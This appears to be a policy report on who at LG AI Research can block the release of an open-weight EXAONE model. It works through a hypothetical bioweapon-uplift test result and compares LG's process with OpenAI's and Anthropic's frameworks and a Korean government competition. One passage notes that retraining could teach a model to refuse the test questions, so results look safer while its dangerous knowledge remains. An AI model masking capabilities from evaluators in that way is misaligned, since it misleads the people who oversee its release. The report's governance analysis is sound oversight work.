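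LG's accounts of its safety work also don't show who can stop a release. LG AI Research's *Inclusive AI* describes testing EXAONE 3.5 and publishing the results, but it mentions no approval step between the tests and the release.

LG Management Development Institute, the laboratory's parent company, is the licensor in its *EXAONE AI Model License Agreement 1.2*. The institute's chief executive could therefore presumably refuse outsiders legal permission to use a model under this licence. Companies usually delegate such decisions, though, so the chief executive may not see each release in advance.

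The largest decisions about EXAONE have been made at an even higher level. According to The Asia Business Daily's *Developed "Exaone 1.0" Just Two Years After Launch*, a bold decision by Koo Kwangmo, the chairman of LG Corp., made EXAONE's development possible. That decision was to start an expensive project, which is a normal matter for a chairman, so it is weak evidence that he approves individual models.

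The co-heads are the most likely people to approve a release, since they run the laboratory and set its deadlines. This is an inference from their jobs, and LG could have given the decision to the ethics committee, one co-head or a separate launch meeting without announcing it.

### Three different powers

People could easily mistake LG's existing controls for a power to stop a release. The table separates them.

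| Power | Who holds it | Documented? | Effect on a dangerous model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Holding up a project with an incomplete assessment | The project management system applies the block. LG doesn't state who can override it | Yes | Delays the project until the team completes the assessment |
| Rejecting a dataset | Lawyers make the final judgement on legal risk | Mostly. LG doesn't explain how it enforces a rejection | Can keep legally risky data out before training |
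| Refusing to publish a finished model | Not stated | No | Would stop the release |

The block on incomplete assessments can't stop a team that has filled in the form. The lawyers' power over datasets is probably real, because executives understand the risk of a copyright lawsuit. But it covers the legal status of the data, not what the finished model can do.

The power to refuse publication is the only control that directly addresses what a model can do. LG may have an internal rule for using it, such as a launch checklist that a co-head signs. If so, LG could easily publish the signer's title.

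### How LG Uplus approves a service

LG Uplus, the group's telecom company, has published a process that does end in an approval. LG AI Research includes it as a case study in its report on 2025. A new AI service goes through these steps:

1. Staff decide whether the service needs a review. Simple rule-based statistical models are exempt.
2. They rate its risk as high, medium or low, using yes-or-no questions that require supporting evidence. They also assess its possible benefits and its negative effects on people and society.
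3. The business department responsible for the service goes through a checklist of 40 items, which LG Uplus condensed from 98.
4. Testers attack the service to find weaknesses.
5. Reviewers consider the results together with the expected benefits, then decide whether the service is suitable for deployment or continued operation. They can ask for changes first.

The laboratory's published process has no such final approval. LG Uplus also has specialists outside the project carry out checks: its quality centre checks safety before launch, its legal office reviews compliance, and its information security centre checks privacy and security.

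The process also has weaknesses. The department that wants to launch the service fills in the checklist itself. Reviewers weigh benefits against risks, which is reasonable for a customer-service assistant, but LG Uplus has not published a level of risk that would rule out a launch regardless of the benefits. Who gives final approval is also unclear. In the February 2026 report, the ethics committee that is to make final decisions was still "scheduled to operate", so some other manager or body was presumably making them at the time.

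LG Electronics also has an AI Committee. It gives executives oversight of AI and lets them make decisions quickly, but LG Electronics doesn't state that the committee approves each product.

Neither company could protect the public from a dangerous EXAONE model through its own review. LG Uplus could refuse to launch a service built on the model, but the laboratory could still publish the weights. The laboratory could copy the final step of LG Uplus's review, but it would need to make changes. LG Uplus reviews a service with a known purpose and can switch it off if something goes wrong. Reviewers of an open-weight model would have to consider what strangers might do with it after removing its safeguards, and they would have only one chance to refuse its release.

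### A dangerous result a week before release

Suppose LG plans to publish a new model's weights next Friday. This Friday, testers find that the model gives real help with a biological weapon. It can explain to someone with little training why an important step keeps failing and how to fix it, and the testers cannot find the same help elsewhere. The table shows how this finding would move through LG's published structure.

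| Stage | What LG has documented | What LG has not stated |
|---|---|---|
| Testers report the result | Internal and outside teams test the models. LG uses their findings to extend its risk list and retrain the model | Who receives an urgent finding, and how quickly |
| The AI Safety Task Force responds | Model researchers, ethics staff and service managers work together to make EXAONE safer | Whether the task force can delay a release or recommend a delay |
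| The AI Ethics Office looks at the case | The office runs the impact assessment | Whether a late discovery reopens an assessment that the team has completed |
| The ethics committee considers it | The committee reviews ethical issues and makes the final decision | Who can call a meeting, how soon, and whether the upload must wait for it |
| Someone decides whether to publish | The co-heads lead the laboratory, and its parent institute has acted as licensor | Who decides, and whether that person must follow the committee |
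| LG informs outsiders | LG AI Research works with South Korea's AI Safety Institute in a consortium | Whether it would tell the institute or the ministry about a dangerous result |

The model researchers would probably hear about the problem first, because LG uses test results to improve the model. The task force includes both researchers and ethics staff, so the AI Ethics Office might learn of it the same day. But the office might not hear until later if the outside testers reported only to the model team, where a manager could decide that the team had the problem under control and nobody else needed to know.

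Several people could delay a release without any formal power to do so. The researcher preparing the upload could refuse to continue, or an ethicist could phone one of the co-heads. Yucheol Kim, the head of strategy, is responsible for AI ethics governance and could raise the matter with the other executives. One of these routes would probably work in this example, because the result is alarming, the evidence is clear, and no sensible executive would want LG associated with a weapon.

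A less certain result would be harder to act on. Suppose one biologist considers the model's advice dangerous, another thinks a determined student could find it in textbooks, and a proper comparison would take three weeks. LG has published no capability threshold that would settle the argument, so the person asking for a delay would have to justify missing the launch date because of a danger that might not be real. A rule that stopped the release until the comparison was complete would help more here than when the danger is obvious.

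LG usually responds to a bad test result by retraining the model, which could also make matters worse. In a week, its researchers might teach the model to refuse all the questions the testers asked. The next test result would then look much better, although the dangerous knowledge would still be in the weights.

LG would have options between publishing everything and cancelling the model. It could offer access through an API, as it did with K-EXAONE 2.5, which would let it filter dangerous requests and block suspicious users. It could also publish a smaller, less capable version, as it did with EXAONE 3.0. LG made those earlier choices for other reasons, but they show that it can release a model without publishing its largest set of weights.

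### The same case at OpenAI and Anthropic

OpenAI and Anthropic, two leading US developers, have published rules that specify who decides on releases. The table uses OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 and Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy of May 2025. Both companies have since changed their rules, so their current procedures may differ.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic | LG AI Research |
|---|---|---|---|
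| Who reviews the evidence | The Safety Advisory Group, an internal panel | Staff who write reports on the model's abilities and safeguards | Not stated for releases |
| Who decides | The chief executive, or a person the chief executive chooses | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | Not stated |
| What the board does | A board committee can review the decision, and the board can reverse it | The board receives the decision and the evidence before the release | Not stated |

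At OpenAI, the testers' result would probably put the model at the "High" level in biology, so the company would have to reduce the risk sufficiently before release. The Safety Advisory Group would review the result and the planned safeguards, then make a recommendation. Because OpenAI's server filters don't work on downloaded copies, the group would have good reason to recommend against publishing the weights. The chief executive could reject that advice, but the board could overrule that decision.

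Anthropic does not publish the weights of its Claude models, so the case fits it less well. Its policy set a similar threshold for help with biological weapons. A model that reached it needed stronger protection against misuse and against theft of its weights. Publishing the weights would make protecting them from theft pointless, so the planned release could not go ahead under those rules. If the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decided to offer the model in another way, they had to share their decision with the board and with the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that elects some of the directors. The policy did not require either body to approve each release.

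These rules don't guarantee a good decision, because in both companies executives with a strong interest in launching the model make the initial decision and usually the final one. But a tester at either company would know who should ultimately receive a serious warning. If the model later caused harm, investigators would know whom to ask about the decision, whereas at LG they would first have to find out who made it.

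### The pressure from the national model project

LG develops its largest models under the Sovereign AI Foundation Model Project, a government competition that gives selected teams computing power and other support. The science ministry started with five teams in August 2025 and planned to narrow them to two by 2027. LG, SK Telecom and the start-up Upstage passed the first stage on 15 January 2026 (The Asia Business Daily, *LG AI Research Institute, SKT, and Upstage Pass National AI Selection Tournament*, 2026). Another start-up, Motif Technologies, then joined through an extra call for applicants, according to 정 (2026), in *독파모 2차도 이변 없었다···LG·SKT·업스테이지 생존*.

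On 18 August, the ministry eliminated Motif despite its strong results on global benchmarks (Lee, 2026, *LG AI Research, SK Telecom, Upstage survive next cut in national AI*). LG had led every category in the first stage, but this time the gaps were small (Money Today, 2026). SK Telecom came first with 70.6 points out of 100, followed by Upstage with 69.9, LG with 69.0 and Motif with 65.8 (Kim, 2026, *Ministry of Science and ICT Releases Detailed Scores for Second Round*). The table shows how the ministry awarded the points (서, 2026, *독파모 2차 세부 평가 공개…SKT·LG 각각 2개 분야 1위*).

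| Part of the evaluation | Maximum | Best score | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| General AI benchmark by Artificial Analysis | 25 | Motif, 11.9 | 9.48 |
| Benchmark by a South Korean public agency | 15 | SK Telecom, 13.4 | 13.05 |
| Ten outside experts | 35 | LG, 29.5 | 28.75 |
| 49 heads of AI start-ups, as users | 15 | SK Telecom, 11.6 | 10.53 |
| 185 members of the public, as users | 10 | LG, 7.6 | 7.03 |

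The public agency's benchmark covered seven subjects, including safety, mathematics and Korean. If all seven counted equally, safety was worth about 2.1 of the 100 points. LG finished 3.2 points ahead of Motif, so on that assumption LG could have scored zero for safety and still reached the next stage. The experts may also have considered safety, but their published criteria were technology, results and plans, and wider impact.

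The timetable left little room for a delay. LG published K-EXAONE 2.0 on 31 July, and the ministry had scheduled the public's test for 8 to 11 August. If testers had found a serious danger on 24 July, LG would have had about two weeks to investigate before the public began using the models. LG might have been able to keep the weights of K-EXAONE 2.0 private and still let the public use the model on LG's own servers.

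It is unclear whether the project's rules would have allowed that. According to 서, all four teams published their weights, but their licences varied. SK Telecom and LG used Apache 2.0, Upstage required other developers to credit its Solar model, and Motif required written permission for commercial use. The teams therefore had some freedom over the terms, but 서 mentions no exception for a model that is too dangerous to publish. A written exception would be useful because a team could then report a danger without fearing that it would lose its place.

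LG has much to lose. The government will provide 1,000 Nvidia B200 chips to the three remaining teams, The Asia Business Daily's *Government* (2026) reported. It is also considering investments of trillions of won and a model led by particular companies, according to Kim's *Top AAII Motif Eliminated* (2026). In Money Today's *National Representative AI Second Selection* (2026), the ministry linked a possible restructuring of the project to how fast the world's leading models are developing. The project's path to 2027 may therefore change, but the possible rewards are growing.

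LG is also under pressure to show faster progress. 박 reported that after the second stage, Lim admitted that the improvement over the first might look modest and called it a necessary technical test on the way to a frontier-class model. Upstage describes the coming stage as the final one (안 and 서, 2026, *'국가대표 AI' 2차 관문 넘은 LG·SKT·업스테이지*). A safety delay in January 2027, LG's target for its next model, would come at a bad time for the people whose work the ministry is about to judge.

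LG and the ministry still have a strong reason to be careful, because a catastrophe involving a state-backed model would also ruin the project and its sponsors. But people under pressure tend to notice a fixed deadline more than an uncertain disaster. A named person with the authority to delay a release, and some protection from blame for doing so, would make the careful choice easier.

### Why a licence can't recall a model

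LG's older licences gave it some legal control over published models. Version 1.2 of its non-commercial licence binds anyone who downloads, installs, copies or uses the model. The non-commercial licences limited the models to uses such as research and required companies to get a separate agreement for commercial products. K-EXAONE's licence also let LG end the agreement with anyone who used the model illegally or harmfully.

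LG can end a user's licence for K-EXAONE, but it cannot recall the model. If LG discovered misuse and identified the user, it could tell them to stop and sue if they refused. But the files would still work, and LG could not see a copy running on a private computer or delete it remotely. A software licence is also unlikely to deter someone willing to commit mass murder.

LG gave up most of its remaining legal control when it switched to Apache 2.0 for K-EXAONE 2.0. The new licence lets people pass the model on, and its copyright permission is "perpetual" and "irrevocable", so LG can't withdraw it from people who follow the terms, even if it later finds the model dangerous. LG could remove its own copy from Hugging Face, but anyone who had downloaded the model could lawfully upload it again.

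This change has real benefits. Start-ups can build products without asking LG's lawyers, and researchers can study the model and publish improved versions.

Releasing a model's weights also limits LG's ability to manage risk throughout the model's life. At a UNESCO forum in February 2024, Yucheol Kim described a risk management system covering research and development, use and disposal, according to The Asia Business Daily's *LG Participates in UNESCO AI Ethics Forum*. LG can switch off and delete a model on its own servers, but with an open-weight model it fully controls only research and development.

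### Does the committee's "final decision" cover releases?

LG gives its AI Ethics Committee "final decision-making" on ethical issues. This could mean that the committee can already refuse a release, because publishing a dangerous model is plainly an ethical issue. It could also mean that the committee decides only the ethical questions someone brings to it, while other managers decide when and how to launch a model.

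The broad reading has some support. LG calls the committee its highest decision-making body for AI ethics, so no other ethics body could overrule it. LG also says the committee verified K-EXAONE's safety, which suggests that it considered at least one major model before release. In the Korean edition of the report on 2025, LG AI Research says the committee handles both ethical disputes and pending matters within the laboratory, and the second category is broad enough to include a planned launch.

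The same evidence also fits the narrow reading, in which the committee checked K-EXAONE and gave its opinion while someone else decided whether to publish it. LG's wording ties the committee's power to ethical issues and doesn't mention releases. The company justified publishing EXAONE 3.0 by its usefulness and its contribution to research. LG AI Research's *Toward Expert AI* likewise says the company hoped to help revitalise the research community. Managers would give those reasons for a strategic decision, though an ethics committee could have approved it too.

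Different evidence would support each reading:

- For the broad reading, LG would need to show a rule that no model's weights can go online without the committee's approval. A dated approval of K-EXAONE 2.0 from before 31 July 2026 would also be good evidence, particularly if it recorded what the committee would have done after a bad test result. A release that the committee had delayed or refused would be stronger still.
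- For the narrow reading, the clearest evidence would be a launch procedure that gives the decision to someone else and consults the committee only when a manager asks. A major release that never went before the committee would also support it, as would staff accounts of executives publishing a model against the committee's advice.

The narrow reading fits the published wording better, because LG mentions ethical issues and never mentions releases, but this evidence is thin. The difference may also be smaller in practice. The committee's members are executives, so the people who approve launches may also sit on it. They could stop a release as managers even if the committee had no power to do so.

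If every release needs the committee's approval, its executives have to look at the testers' results before the model is uploaded. But if the committee only reviews cases that someone refers to it, a dangerous model could go online because the one person who knew about the danger expected a colleague to report it.
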